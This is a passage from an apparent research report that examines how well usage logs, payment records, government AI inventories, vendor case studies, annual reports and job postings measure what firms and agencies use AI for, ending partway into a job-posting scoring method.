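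Researchers' own rules exclude some usage. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. The share of users who submitted at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. But this part of the study covers only individual accounts whose owners had let OpenAI train on their data, so it is stronger evidence that people are delegating bigger tasks than that firms are.

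None of the logs covers conventional predictive AI such as the lender's credit model. A partial exception is that some firms now ask a language model to do the scoring, and the résumé evaluations in Anthropic's data may be an example. Counting them would show how often firms score people with language models, but would be little help in estimating how often firms score people overall.

### Automation in the logs and augmentation in the surveys

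In August 2025, 77% of API records were labeled automation, 12% augmentation, and 11% neither. Chat, labeled the same way, was split almost evenly between automation and augmentation. Automation covers tasks the user hands over whole ("directive" use) and tasks on which the user only passes back feedback ("feedback loops").

Automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of the tasks in the API data, compared with 47% in chat. The API figure may be slightly too high, because Anthropic hid very rare patterns to protect privacy and counted them as zero.

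The percentages also depend on the classifier. When Appel and colleagues ran the August chat data through an older version of Claude, the automation share was 45%, compared with 49% for the newer version. Anthropic reports that automation on the API fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, so the 77% is out of date. Claude Code's share of the traffic was growing at the time, and developers who correct their agent as it works may account for some of the fall. A change in the mix of customers can lower the average even if no firm automates less.

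Surveys seem to show the opposite. In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, 66% of the firms that saw an effect on workers' tasks reported only augmentation. Both results can be right, partly because surveys count firms and logs count requests. For example, 20 firms might use a model through an API. One sorts 90,000 emails a month without human involvement. At each of the other 19, staff send 500 requests a month through a writing tool and revise the drafts with it. About 90% of the requests would then be automated, even though 95% of the firms use AI only to augment.

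Automation also means something different in each source. Anthropic's label describes an exchange of text, while the survey question is about an employee's work. If a developer hands a bug to an agent and then reviews the repair, the log shows a directive request, but the developer's manager would probably report that AI helped with a task the developer still does. A program that summarizes thousands of product reviews nobody used to read is also automated, but it doesn't take over a task that any employee was doing.

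A program that sends one request and passes on the answer can do little except delegate. Much of the gap in delegation between API and chat use therefore reflects the channel, and the 77% does not measure how many tasks employees have lost. To learn that, researchers would have to ask the firms that send the requests. Anthropic has linked survey answers to usage data for about 9,700 people, but those data cover chat, Cowork and Claude Code, not software that calls the model on its own.

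## Payments, procurement contracts and public registers

Firms leave a record of their AI use when they pay for it, and public bodies create more records when they publish contracts or enter AI systems in registers. These administrative records don't depend on a manager's memory, as survey answers can. They can also cover many vendors, unlike a single provider's usage log. But most were not designed to show what AI is used for.

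### How a payment becomes a data point

The Ramp AI Index draws on the card payments and invoices of more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp's platform. Businesses upload a receipt or bill after a purchase, software extracts the text of each line, and Ramp identifies AI products from the merchant's name and the line items (Ramp, 2026). A business counts as an adopter in any month in which it paid for at least one AI product. In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier.

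The line items matter because a merchant's name often doesn't show what the firm bought. An invoice from Amazon may be for storage, ordinary computing or calls to a language model. If the only line item is "cloud services", the invoice doesn't show which.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) counts a business as an AI adopter if it has ever paid a provider on its list. The list includes companies with AI at the core of their products and others that have invested substantially in AI, so a firm that bought customer-management software could count as an adopter even if it never used the AI features. Chase (2026), from the group's retail bank, searches the text of card transactions and also checks the amount, presumably because a subscription has a recognizable price.

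### Why two payment datasets disagree

Both companies published a rate for December 2025:

| | Ramp | JPMorganChase |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Customers of a card and invoice platform | 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts between 2019 and 2025 |
| A firm counts if | It paid for AI that month | It had paid for AI at least once since 2019 |
| Rate | 46.6% | 17.7% |

Survey wording can't explain this gap because neither company used a survey. Their definitions should make JPMorganChase's rate higher than Ramp's, not lower, because JPMorganChase still counts a firm that tried an AI tool once in 2021 and gave it up, while Ramp does not.

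Most of the gap between the JPMorganChase and Ramp figures probably comes from which businesses they cover. JPMorganChase includes owners with no staff, of whom 15.3% had paid for AI, compared with 26.1% of employers. The overall rate of 17.7% implies that only about 22% of the businesses were employers. Even the employers' rate is far below Ramp's. Ramp acknowledges that most American firms are smaller than its typical customer, and that its customers grow faster and are more open to new technology, although software startups make up less than 10% of them. JPMorganChase may also miss subscriptions that a business pays for with another bank's card.

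JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7% is close to the Census Bureau's 17.8% for the same period. This is weak confirmation, because the two measures differ so much that they could agree by accident. The Census survey covers only employers and a two-week period, while the JPMorganChase figure includes businesses without staff and goes back seven years.

Ramp publishes its AI adoption rates by size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights, but reweighting does little to close the gap with the Census survey, whose rate was 24.6% in early October 2026. Ramp's rate is 50.0% among small businesses and 65.7% among large ones, so if every American firm were small by Ramp's definition, the overall rate would fall by only about six points. Even the lowest of the seven sectors Ramp lists, accommodation and food, is at 33.0%. Either the firms that choose Ramp differ from others of the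 same size and sector, or the Census survey misses many paying users. The JPMorganChase figures suggest that the first explains a good part of the gap.

The sample also changes over time. The index started with more than 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 (Ramp, 2025), so most businesses now in it joined later, and they may account for part of the rise in the rate. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the company also changed its method in June 2026 to better capture large firms' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Unless Ramp recalculated the earlier months, some of the growth since then comes from better detection.

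People who repeat the figure can easily leave out these limits. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now carries the index in FRED, its public database. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by reporting that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, although the figure describes only Ramp's customers.

### What payments miss, and what they show about use

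Payment data leave out free tools and staff who use personal accounts for work, so Ramp thinks its index probably understates adoption. It made the same point in 2025 in reply to critics who said its customers are unusually likely to buy AI, an objection it called fair. The missing use lowers the estimate and the customer mix raises it, but nobody has measured either bias, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

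AI that comes with other software is harder to measure from payments. Ramp put Google's adoption rate at 4.3% in December 2025 and warned that this was probably too low, because many firms get Google's Gemini model at no extra charge with their office software. The vendor rates Ramp published for September 2026 do not include Microsoft. A firm whose staff use AI mainly through their email and word processor could appear not to use AI.

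A payment also doesn't show how much anyone uses the product. The investor Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a firm can pay for a subscription its staff rarely open. Ramp's spending figures help a little. Among firms that pay for AI, the median spends $15.70 per employee per month and the median firm in the top 1% spends $9,567.53, about 600 times as much, but the adoption rate counts each firm once.

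Ramp's vendor figures suggest that a usage log from either Anthropic or OpenAI leaves out some of the AI that many of that company's customers pay for. In September 2026, 43.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. At least 28.5% must therefore have paid both, which is more than half of those who paid for any AI. The API data of Demirer and colleagues suggested that firms rely mostly on one model, but Ramp's figures also include subscriptions.

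Payments give only a rough idea of what firms use AI for. JPMorganChase sorts the tools that small businesses buy into types such as generative AI, marketing, customer relationship management, and audio and video processing. Most early purchases were for marketing tools, but by 2025 generative AI took the largest share of payments in every industry. The share of paying firms that bought only one service fell from 89% in 2019 to 72% in 2025, while the share that bought three or more rose from under 1% to 9%.

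This shift has made payments less informative about purpose. A bill for a marketing tool shows which business function the firm bought it for, but a $20 chatbot subscription could serve any of the 15 functions in the Census Bureau's questionnaire. Systems that a firm builds itself hardly appear in payment data. The invented lender would count as an adopter because of its writing assistant and coding agent, and building ten more scoring models would not change the adoption rate.

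### Finding AI in government contracts

Private firms seldom publish their contracts, but governments publish many of theirs. A contract notice usually lists the buyer, supplier, value and dates, with a short description and a code for the category of goods or services. Researchers can search the descriptions for terms such as "machine learning". They can also select contracts by category code, but most codes cover broad classes such as software or IT consulting, so this returns many contracts without AI. Or they can use a language model to classify each description by whether the purchase involves AI. This could identify software that matches faces to passport photos even if the notice never mentions AI.

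All of these methods depend on the buyer having described the technology, and often the buyer did not. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between April 2024 and March 2026, the GAO compared the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with documents and interviews to find missing systems. One was the biometric identity check that the company ID.me runs for the IRS. The officials in charge of that contract had not known that ID.me was using AI. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that IRS criminal investigators had under contract.

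IRS procurement officials told auditors that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention the technology. As of May 2025, the officials had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. An official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. Such searches would find some contracts, but no search, by keyword or by language model, can find AI in a contract that asks only for identity checks.

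A researcher can easily notice a keyword search's false matches and overlook what it missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts involve AI, and a search returns 40 contracts, of which 20 involve AI. By reading those 40, the researcher can remove the 20 false matches, but the 20 left to report are less than half the true number. The other 30 AI contracts are among the 960 that the search did not return. A random sample of 100 of these would contain about three, so even a rough estimate of how many the search missed requires reading many contracts.

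Contract records have other gaps:

- **Framework agreements.** One agreement can set terms for many buyers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a federal program, OneGov, that negotiates software prices so that each agency doesn't have to. A notice for such a deal shows the supplier and the terms, but not which offices use the software or why.
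- **Subcontracts and resale.** Brookings cites press reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's model Claude through its contract with the software company Palantir. Anyone who searched for Anthropic among the suppliers would miss this.
- **Larger systems.** AI that arrives as a feature of an office suite or a case-management system may have no line of its own.
- **Classified work.** Governments don't publish notices for it in any usable detail.

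Even a complete search of complete contract notices would miss the AI systems that agencies build themselves. In the federal inventory of AI uses, 36% of the entries that record how the system was obtained were developed in-house, so a search of contracts could find at most 64% of them. The limit is 72% for systems already in full operation, which involve contractors more often. Spending totals also miss some in-house work. Two IRS units estimated that they had spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024, but the estimate excluded maintenance and some staff costs, and the excluded staff costs alone could add more than 30%.

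Contract records may improve because agencies must now require vendors to disclose their use of AI when appropriate. This rule took effect in late 2025, so it does little for older contracts.

### The US federal inventory

A 2020 executive order and a later law require American agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 list has 3,611 individual entries. Each entry is a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. A use case is close to an application as defined at the start, so the inventory is one of the few large datasets that count applications.

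The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the rules for the federal AI inventory in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Every agency must report except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. National security systems are exempt. Basic and applied research is also exempt unless it aims at an application for the agency, significantly influences decisions about individuals or is due to move into operation. Agencies may withhold entries from the public version where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment. According to Brookings, the inventory doesn't account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed in 2025.

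A rule that lets agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, on a separate list, affects the inventory's composition more than any of these exemptions. These uses include drafting documents, improving writing, summarizing long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code, which are close to the tasks that dominate the logs of workplace chat assistants. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that an OMB official said at a 2026 event that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot can be a single line on the separate list, while a research team's image classifier gets its own entry among the 3,611. Some agencies publish more than the list requires. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, comes with estimated license counts for each everyday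 use.

The inventory therefore understates generative AI and makes predictive AI look relatively common. Castellacci could classify 1,140 of the entries by technology, and 47% of those were analytical (predictive), 37% generative and 16% perceptual. If agencies had to list every office's chatbot, the generative share would be much higher.

The total also includes systems that nobody is using yet, or any longer. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of OMB's file, counts the entries by stage:

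| Stage | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| Not stated | 338 | 9% |

Only 1,040 of the 3,611 are known to be in full operation, so treating the headline number as the amount of AI the government runs would overstate it by a factor of about three.

### Bought, built or both

The form US agencies use to report their AI uses has fields for the problem an AI system should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, its vendor and whether it uses personal data. Surveys and usage logs rarely record this much about a single application. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the vendor names to find that 102 uses run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and that Claude appears 25 times. Such entries can go out of date quickly. For example,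 the Trump administration later ordered agencies to stop using software from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Many fields are blank, however. Castellacci found that only 44% of the entries record how the agency obtained the system. Of those, 37% were bought from a supplier, 36% were built in-house and 27% combined the two. Using the same records, Brookings found that contractors were involved in about 63% of the entries that give this information, close to Castellacci's total of 64% (37% plus 27%).

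With 56% of the answers missing, these shares are weak evidence about the whole inventory. The entries known to be purchases make up 16% of the total (0.44 × 0.37). The true share would be 16% if none of the blank entries were purchases and 72% if all of them were. It surely lies between these extremes, but the data alone can't narrow the range.

Some of the blanks are legitimate. OMB requires different fields depending on a system's stage and risk, so an agency may not have to say who will build a system it is still planning. About 1,590 entries answer the question, which is close to the number of pilots and deployed systems (1,480). If agencies mostly skipped the question for planned systems, the 37–36–27 split describes systems that have at least been piloted.

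The split also changes with the stage of development. Brookings found that contractors and in-house teams have roughly equal shares of the projects that agencies have not yet deployed, but contractors are involved in 72% of deployed projects. This could be because newer projects rely more on the agencies' own staff, or because in-house prototypes are less likely to reach full use. Brookings leaves both explanations open, and one year's inventory isn't enough to tell which is right.

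Castellacci says that agencies developing AI in-house are mostly rebuilding capabilities they could have bought, because agencies aren't AI suppliers. That may be true of an internal chatbot, but it is less obviously true of a model that estimates tax fraud from confidential returns, since no vendor has the data to train one.

### How complete the inventory is

Analysts disagree on basic counts. Brookings reports 41 agencies and 69% growth in reported AI uses since 2024, while Government Executive reports 56 agencies and 105% growth. Government Executive's 2024 total is 1,757, but the Brookings percentage implies about 2,140, so the two may have used different versions of the 2024 inventory. The agency counts may differ because some agencies submitted only a certification or a list of everyday uses.

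The growth in the federal AI inventory partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. It had started to report research projects that it previously left out. Entries from the rest of the government grew by about 50%, and some of that probably reflects clearer instructions. NASA's new reading of the rules also made science the most common topic in the inventory.

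Agencies also differ in what they count as a use. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R, while others did not, and that different offices listed the same tool several times with different classifications. More than 85% of the deployed uses that agencies label "high-impact" lack some of the required information on risk measures.

GAO has audited the inventories several times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the 2022 inventories of 20 large agencies, which held about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five agencies had given comprehensive information on every use, while the other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors. Two inventories contained systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

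The 2026 audit of the IRS goes deeper because the auditors could compare the agency's public list of AI uses with its internal one. In December 2024 the public list had 49 uses, 46% of the 107 on the internal list. Most of these omissions are legal, since agencies may leave out sensitive systems and some research. But the internal list had gaps too. When the IRS first published an inventory in August 2022, it reported 10 uses, but at least 43 others that it added later were already under way. One system, which looks for possible insider threats among the agency's users, started in November 2022 but entered the inventory only in June 2025. Part of the increase from 10 listed uses to 126 in three years therefore came from adding uses that already existed.

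GAO found that 62 entries in the June 2025 list had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews early that year because of staff cuts, and officials told GAO that they preferred a partial entry to none.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about how to count uses. One entry covered a tool that the IRS first developed to choose tax returns for research audits and that two other units now use to choose returns for audits of suspected noncompliance. The IRS counted this as one use because the goal was similar. GAO thought each setting should have its own entry because the risks and the affected taxpayers differ. For a count by business function and purpose, GAO's approach is better, and any total that follows the IRS's practice is too low.

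Another audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), found that the Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until March 2026, although the requirement dates from 2020. Agency officials could not determine why.

The IRS's omissions from the public list were concentrated in contracted AI and law enforcement, and the rules for public reporting also let agencies withhold sensitive systems. An analyst who used the list to compare buying with building, or back-office work with enforcement, would therefore undercount contracted systems and enforcement uses.

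### The British and European registers

Britain's counterpart is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It requires central government departments, and increasingly local authorities and health bodies, to publish a record of algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. Castellacci counted 141 records in August 2026. The records can't be downloaded as a file, so researchers must open them one by one.

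The American inventory has about 26 times as many entries as the British register, but the two have different criteria for inclusion, so the ratio doesn't measure relative AI use. For example, a planned system for sorting satellite images would belong in the American inventory but probably not in the British register. Castellacci considers the British register too small for statistics and takes only individual examples from it, such as the tax authority's digital assistant and a system that sorts possible benefit fraud for investigation. The register's detailed records make it useful for this.

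The European Union's register would be the only one of the three to cover private companies on a large scale. The AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk systems, including many that firms use for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must register each system, and public bodies must register the ones they use. Systems for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

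A private firm that buys a high-risk system doesn't have to register its use. A recruitment tool would therefore have one entry from its developer, however many employers use it. But a firm that develops a high-risk system for itself counts as the developer, so the invented lender would have to register its credit model if it were European. That model doesn't show up in payments, contracts or chat logs.

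These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 under the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. Researchers can't use the database to measure how firms score people until those firms have to fill it in.

### Can government records stand in for firms?

Government records are a poor guide to what private firms mostly use AI for, because governments and firms do different work. Sales and marketing is the most common use among American firms, but it is not one of the 12 topics in AI Analytics' count of the federal inventory. The largest topic is science, with 758 entries, and law enforcement has 285, but few companies do much of either.

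The comparison with companies is more reasonable for work that every large organization has to do. Administration, IT, cybersecurity, and procurement and finance together account for 961 entries, or 27% of the inventory. A system that routes help-desk tickets at a ministry is probably much like one at a bank. Even for this work, agencies and companies may obtain AI differently. Castellacci warns that security and data rules may push agencies to build more themselves and to favor efficiency over other goals. The 36% built in-house should not be applied to companies, especially small ones with no developers.

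Government records do show that predictive systems remain common when someone has to list each application, although listing everyday uses separately makes these systems look more common than they are. Outsiders with access to internal documents have also checked how complete the government records are, which almost never happens with private data. If a tax agency did not know that one of its main contractors was using AI, despite a legal duty to list its AI, a team to collect the entries and an outside auditor, a manager answering a voluntary survey for a company of the same size is unlikely to know more.

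## Vendor case studies and company statements

Unlike U.S. federal agencies, private firms rarely have to list their AI applications, so most of what they publish about them is voluntary. AI vendors post customer stories, collect them in catalogs and submit them for awards. Publicly traded companies also describe their AI in annual reports and on calls with investors. These accounts can describe a single application in more detail than almost any survey, but the people who produce them want to sell a product or reassure shareholders.

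### How a customer story comes about

Vendors usually write case studies about satisfied customers who are willing to be named. The vendor and customer agree on the text and on which favorable figure, if any, to include. For example, SAP's *KPMG* (2025) describes how the accounting and consulting group KPMG uses Joule for Consultants, a chat assistant from the business software company SAP. About 7,000 KPMG consultants install SAP's software for clients, so KPMG is SAP's business partner as well as its customer. The case study reports higher productivity and fewer errors but gives no measurements.

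Published numbers can mislead even when each is correct. Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service assistant to 100 firms, 20 of the projects succeed, and the vendor publishes only the best 10.

| Outcome | Projects | Time saved per call | Stories published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large success | 10 | 40% | 10 |
| Modest success | 10 | 20% | 0 |
| No change | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Calls take longer | 20 | −10% | 0 |

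The published average is 40%. The average for all 100 projects is

(10 × 40 + 10 × 20 + 60 × 0 + 20 × (−10)) / 100 = 4%

and the typical project saved nothing. If the vendor had sold the assistant to 1,000 firms and the other 990 had gained nothing, the same ten stories would have appeared and the true average would have been 0.4%. Publishing all 20 successes would still give an average of 30%. Readers would need to know how the other projects went, and vendors have little reason to tell them.

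### The SAP and KPMG figures

KPMG's use of the SAP assistant later became one of the best-known cases in MINDS, the World Economic Forum's award program for AI applications. In June 2025, Basso and Li (2025) presented the first winners on the Forum's website in *What's working in AI?*. They wrote that SAP projected savings of 1.5 hours per consultant per day and a fall in rework from 15% to 7.5%. A month later, SAP (2025) advertised nearly the same numbers as general benefits of the product, with a disclaimer that they were estimates. The World Economic Forum's *Proof over Promise* (2026), a white paper written with the consultancy Accenture, then listed the figures in a table of "measurable impacts". Castellacci cites the white paper and describes the figures as actual results at KPMG.

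| Date | Source | Rework or errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Basso and Li | Projected to fall from 15% to 7.5% | Projected saving of 1.5 hours a day |
| July 2025 | SAP | Estimated 50% reduction | Estimated saving of 1.5 hours a day |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum | Reduced by 50% | 1.5 hours a day saved |
| November 2026 | Castellacci | Fell by half | Consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day |

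These results are probably SAP's projections, repeated without their qualifications, although KPMG may have measured the results in the meantime and found that they matched the projections exactly. The white paper itself, in a box on the same case, describes the halved rework and faster migrations as aims.

The white paper and Basso and Li both give 18% for the gain in project speed, but Basso and Li wrote that projects could shrink from 18 months to 15.5, which is a 14% cut in duration or a 16% increase in speed. A 15.5-month project that ended by January 2026 must have started by about October 2024, roughly six months or more before SAP put the assistant on general sale. KPMG had early access, but few if any projects could have used the assistant from start to finish by January 2026.

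To treat the error figure as evidence, readers would need a clear definition of it. SAP applies the 50% to design iterations and rework, the white paper to coding mistakes that required rework, and Castellacci to coding errors. Readers would also need the number of projects behind the figure and a comparison with similar projects that did not use the assistant, since easier projects or more experienced staff could also reduce rework. KPMG could have made this comparison during its rollout, which had reached 29 of its member firms according to an SAP-sponsored article in the trade publication VentureBeat. It could have given firms access in random order and compared those with the assistant to those still waiting.

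To be reliable, the figure of 90 minutes saved a day would have to come from work records and account for time spent checking the assistant's answers. The sponsored article describes a feedback tool that asks consultants how much time "they think they're saving". Their estimates are useful for improving a product, but people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without the assistant.

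Other published evidence gives reasons for caution. In SAP's *Wipro* (2025), another consulting firm reports that the same assistant cut rework by 25%, half the KPMG figure. KPMG's (2025) brochure promoting its work with SAP reports that none of the business leaders surveyed believed they could yet measure the return on generative AI.

The KPMG story also shows how a case study can mislead readers about the nature of an application. Castellacci argues that competitors can't buy what KPMG has, because the assistant draws on KPMG's own archive of 200,000 pages and three million documents. But SAP says the 200,000 pages are SAP documentation, and an SAP product page lists three million non-public documents among the content that comes with the assistant. Unless KPMG added material of its own, which the product allows, its competitors can buy the same archive, and the case looks much more like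 ordinary adoption.

### How the MINDS cases are chosen

Organizations apply to MINDS themselves, and the World Economic Forum judges applications on impact, novelty and responsibility, so firms with a disappointing project have little reason to apply. According to the Forum's *From Potential to Performance* (2026), it draws up a shortlist and an independent council picks the winners. The Forum's *MINDS* page reports that the program has selected 49 projects and promises winners exposure through the Forum's media channels and events.

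The white paper describes the applicants as self-selected and states that its findings are not a representative survey. Yet it concludes that organizations that focus narrowly on technology or quick returns consistently struggle to expand their use of AI. Supporting that conclusion would require a sample that includes failures, and a pool of award applicants is unlikely to contain many.

The judges' criteria also affect which uses appear. Drafting emails with a chatbot would score poorly on novelty, although writing is the main use of chat assistants at work. Of the 33 MINDS records that Castellacci coded, 57% use analytical (predictive) AI, 25% generative AI and 18% perceptual AI. The cohort is therefore useful for finding forecasting, inspection and control systems, which language model logs miss, but it is poor evidence of how common they are.

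The published results also suggest that nobody checked the figures closely. The white paper's table of measurable impacts includes projected savings and a target of zero customer complaints. For the French company Phagos, the table lists a 100% success rate against salmonella in chickens, but a longer description in the same paper names the bacterium as *E. coli*. According to the Forum's press release, a Chinese energy institute cut energy use by 95%. For the same project, the table lists better price forecasts and higher revenue but no energy saving.

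### Catalogs and attempts to code them

Google Cloud publishes a much larger collection, *1,302 real-world gen AI use cases from the world's leading organizations* (Renner and Chaban, 2024), which grew from 101 entries in April 2024 to 1,302 in the April 2026 edition. Renner and Chaban sort the entries into 11 industries and six kinds of agent (customer, employee, creative, code, data and security). Most entries are a few lines long and name the customer, the Google products and the task. Some give a result, such as a 30% lower workload for customer-service staff at the carmaker Luxgen, but many give none.

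Growth in the catalog measures how many stories Google has collected, not how much AI its customers use. Only 301 of the 1,302 entries are new in the latest edition. The rest carry over from earlier ones, whether or not the customer still uses the system. Although the title refers to generative AI, the entry for Routematic, an Indian employee transport company, describes only a move to Google's cloud. Other entries describe products that consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte sell, so one entry may represent many users or very few.

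Market researchers have tried to turn public stories like these into statistics. IoT Analytics' *The top 10 enterprise generative AI applications* classifies 530 generative AI projects that the firm found by searching the internet for those made public between May 2022 and September 2024. TelcoNews' *Customer support leads global adoption of enterprise generative AI* (2025) reports that the firm sorted the projects into 68 business activities. Resolving customers' issues was the most common, at 35% of projects.

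The 2026 edition from IoT Analytics puts issue resolution at 10.8% of projects, well behind process optimization (52.2%), content creation for marketing (30.1%) and handling customer inquiries (22.2%). Companies probably did not abandon customer support that quickly. The drop from the earlier 35% may come mainly from splitting a category, since inquiry handling and issue resolution together could cover up to 33% of projects. The ten leading shares add up to 183%, so many projects have more than one label.

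Both editions include only publicized projects, and the first also required enough detail to classify them. A bank has less reason to publicize a system that helps it decide whose account to close than one that answers customers' questions. Software development accounts for only 16.5% of projects in the newer edition but about half of API use, partly because each project counts once, however heavily the customer uses it.

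### Annual reports and investor calls

Annual reports are likely to be more complete than vendor case studies because listed companies must publish them whether or not their AI projects succeed. British law requires the reports to describe the company's main risks. Auditors must check that this part of the report is consistent with the accounts, but they do not check whether the company's AI systems work.

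Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied 9,821 reports from 1,362 British listed companies. Their software searched for AI product names and terms such as "machine learning", and extracted each match with the two paragraphs before and after it, which gave 24,189 passages. A language model then labeled each passage as describing adoption, risk, a vendor or actual harm, or as only mentioning AI in general terms. A passage counted as adoption only if the company described a system it was using.

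The share of reports with at least one adoption passage rose from 13.8% in 2020 to 45.2% in 2025, and the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%.

The adoption figure is less reliable than the risk figure. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with 474 passages a person had labeled, then resolved the disagreements. The model found 97% of the passages that described adoption, but only 57% of its adoption labels were correct, compared with 82% of its risk labels. Of the 474 passages, 147 described adoption, so the model labeled about 250 that way, including about a third of the passages that did not describe it. If errors are independent, a report with three general passages about AI and no real adoption would have a 70% chance of being counted as describing adoption.

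A report with more passages about AI has more chances of being wrongly labeled an adopter, so some of the measured rise in adoption may come from companies writing more about AI. In both 2020 and 2025, about 70% of the reports that mentioned AI counted as adopters. The adoption series therefore adds little to a simple count of reports that mention AI.

Even perfect adoption labels would not show what companies use AI for. The model also sorted adoption into conventional machine learning, language models and agents, but its agreement with the human labels on these categories was only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jaworski and Sutton did not analyze the categories, so the data do not yet show how listed companies divide their AI use between predictive and generative systems.

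Text measures also reflect things other than AI use. Companies on AIM, the London exchange's market for smaller firms, disclose AI risks far less often than those on the main market. They may use less AI, but they also face lighter reporting rules. The share of reports that mention AI risk tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release, when boards had a new reason to discuss the subject. Counts of AI terms in earnings call transcripts have the same weakness, because they can reflect analysts' interest in AI unless the researcher separates analysts' questions from managers' statements.

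Most of what companies write about AI risk is also generic. Jaworski and Sutton rated the risk disclosure in only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as substantive, meaning that it described a specific mechanism and concrete controls or targets. They found past harm from AI in only seven reports in the whole collection. British companies probably seldom write about such harm, so annual reports are a poor guide to how often it happens.

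### False claims about AI

Some companies have made false statements about their AI, not just vague ones. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over such statements. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that guided its investments, but the SEC found that it could not do this. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company formerly listed on Nasdaq. Presto had claimed that its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of them.

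These cases show that false claims reach investors, including through official filings, but not how common such claims are. The SEC investigates few companies and can act only on statements specific enough to be false. Presto's claim could be checked against its orders, but a statement that a company "is exploring AI across the business" could hardly be proved wrong. Because companies risk enforcement mainly when they make specific claims, those claims are more believable than vague ones. This is a good reason for text measures to give more weight to named systems and concrete numbers than to general enthusiasm.

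### Workflows and rare uses

Despite their faults, company stories provide details that the other sources cannot. A survey could record KPMG's use of the SAP assistant as IT, and usage logs would probably show much of it as looking up information. The sponsored article describes what the consultants do with the answers. In design workshops with clients, they often had to postpone technical questions unless an experienced colleague was in the room, and now they can look up the answers on the spot. Junior consultants also use the assistant to prepare bids for new work. A researcher who wanted to measure the assistant's benefit could therefore count postponed questions, which no survey covers.

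The MINDS cases also describe how people and software divide work. In a Chinese cervical cancer screening system, AI reviews the samples first and sends unclear cases to specialists. Siemens lets AI adjust heating and cooling in buildings by itself, though people can override it. Surveys and logs would record each arrangement only as automation or augmentation.

Buyers' own accounts can include projects they turned down, which vendors' stories leave out. *AI Strategy* (2026) describes how Compass, an American real estate brokerage, chose among scores of possible AI products. It funded a tool that identifies likely home sellers, and the project succeeded. A pricing tool based on how long homes take to sell looked attractive but turned out to be a poor priority. Compass still chose which examples to publish, but they show what it considered before spending money.

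A single accurate account is enough to show that a use exists, even if no log or survey records it. According to Google's catalog, 704 Apps, which makes software for passenger transport, sends audio of conversations in cars to a language model that rates their emotional "temperature" and flags words such as "robbery". Another entry describes a debt-collection platform from the Spanish firm atmira that handles about 114 million requests a month. In the Census Bureau's list of business functions, the first might count as customer service and the second as finance and accounting.

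## Job postings and employee records

A company can describe its AI to investors in general terms, but to hire someone to build a fraud model, it has to advertise for that skill. Employers post these advertisements online, and many of the people they hire later describe their work on LinkedIn. Economists have used both kinds of text to estimate which firms use AI and, more recently, what they use it for.

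### Scoring a job

Researchers usually collect job postings or résumés, decide which skills indicate AI, score each job by its skills, and add up the results by firm. Many buy postings from Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass Technologies), which gathers them from job boards and employers' websites, removes duplicates, and tags each with standard skills.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, combined 180 million US postings from 2007 and 2010–2018 with the career histories of 535 million people worldwide. They started with four core skills: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. For every skill s, they calculated

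w_s = (postings that require s and also mention a core AI skill) / (all postings that require s)

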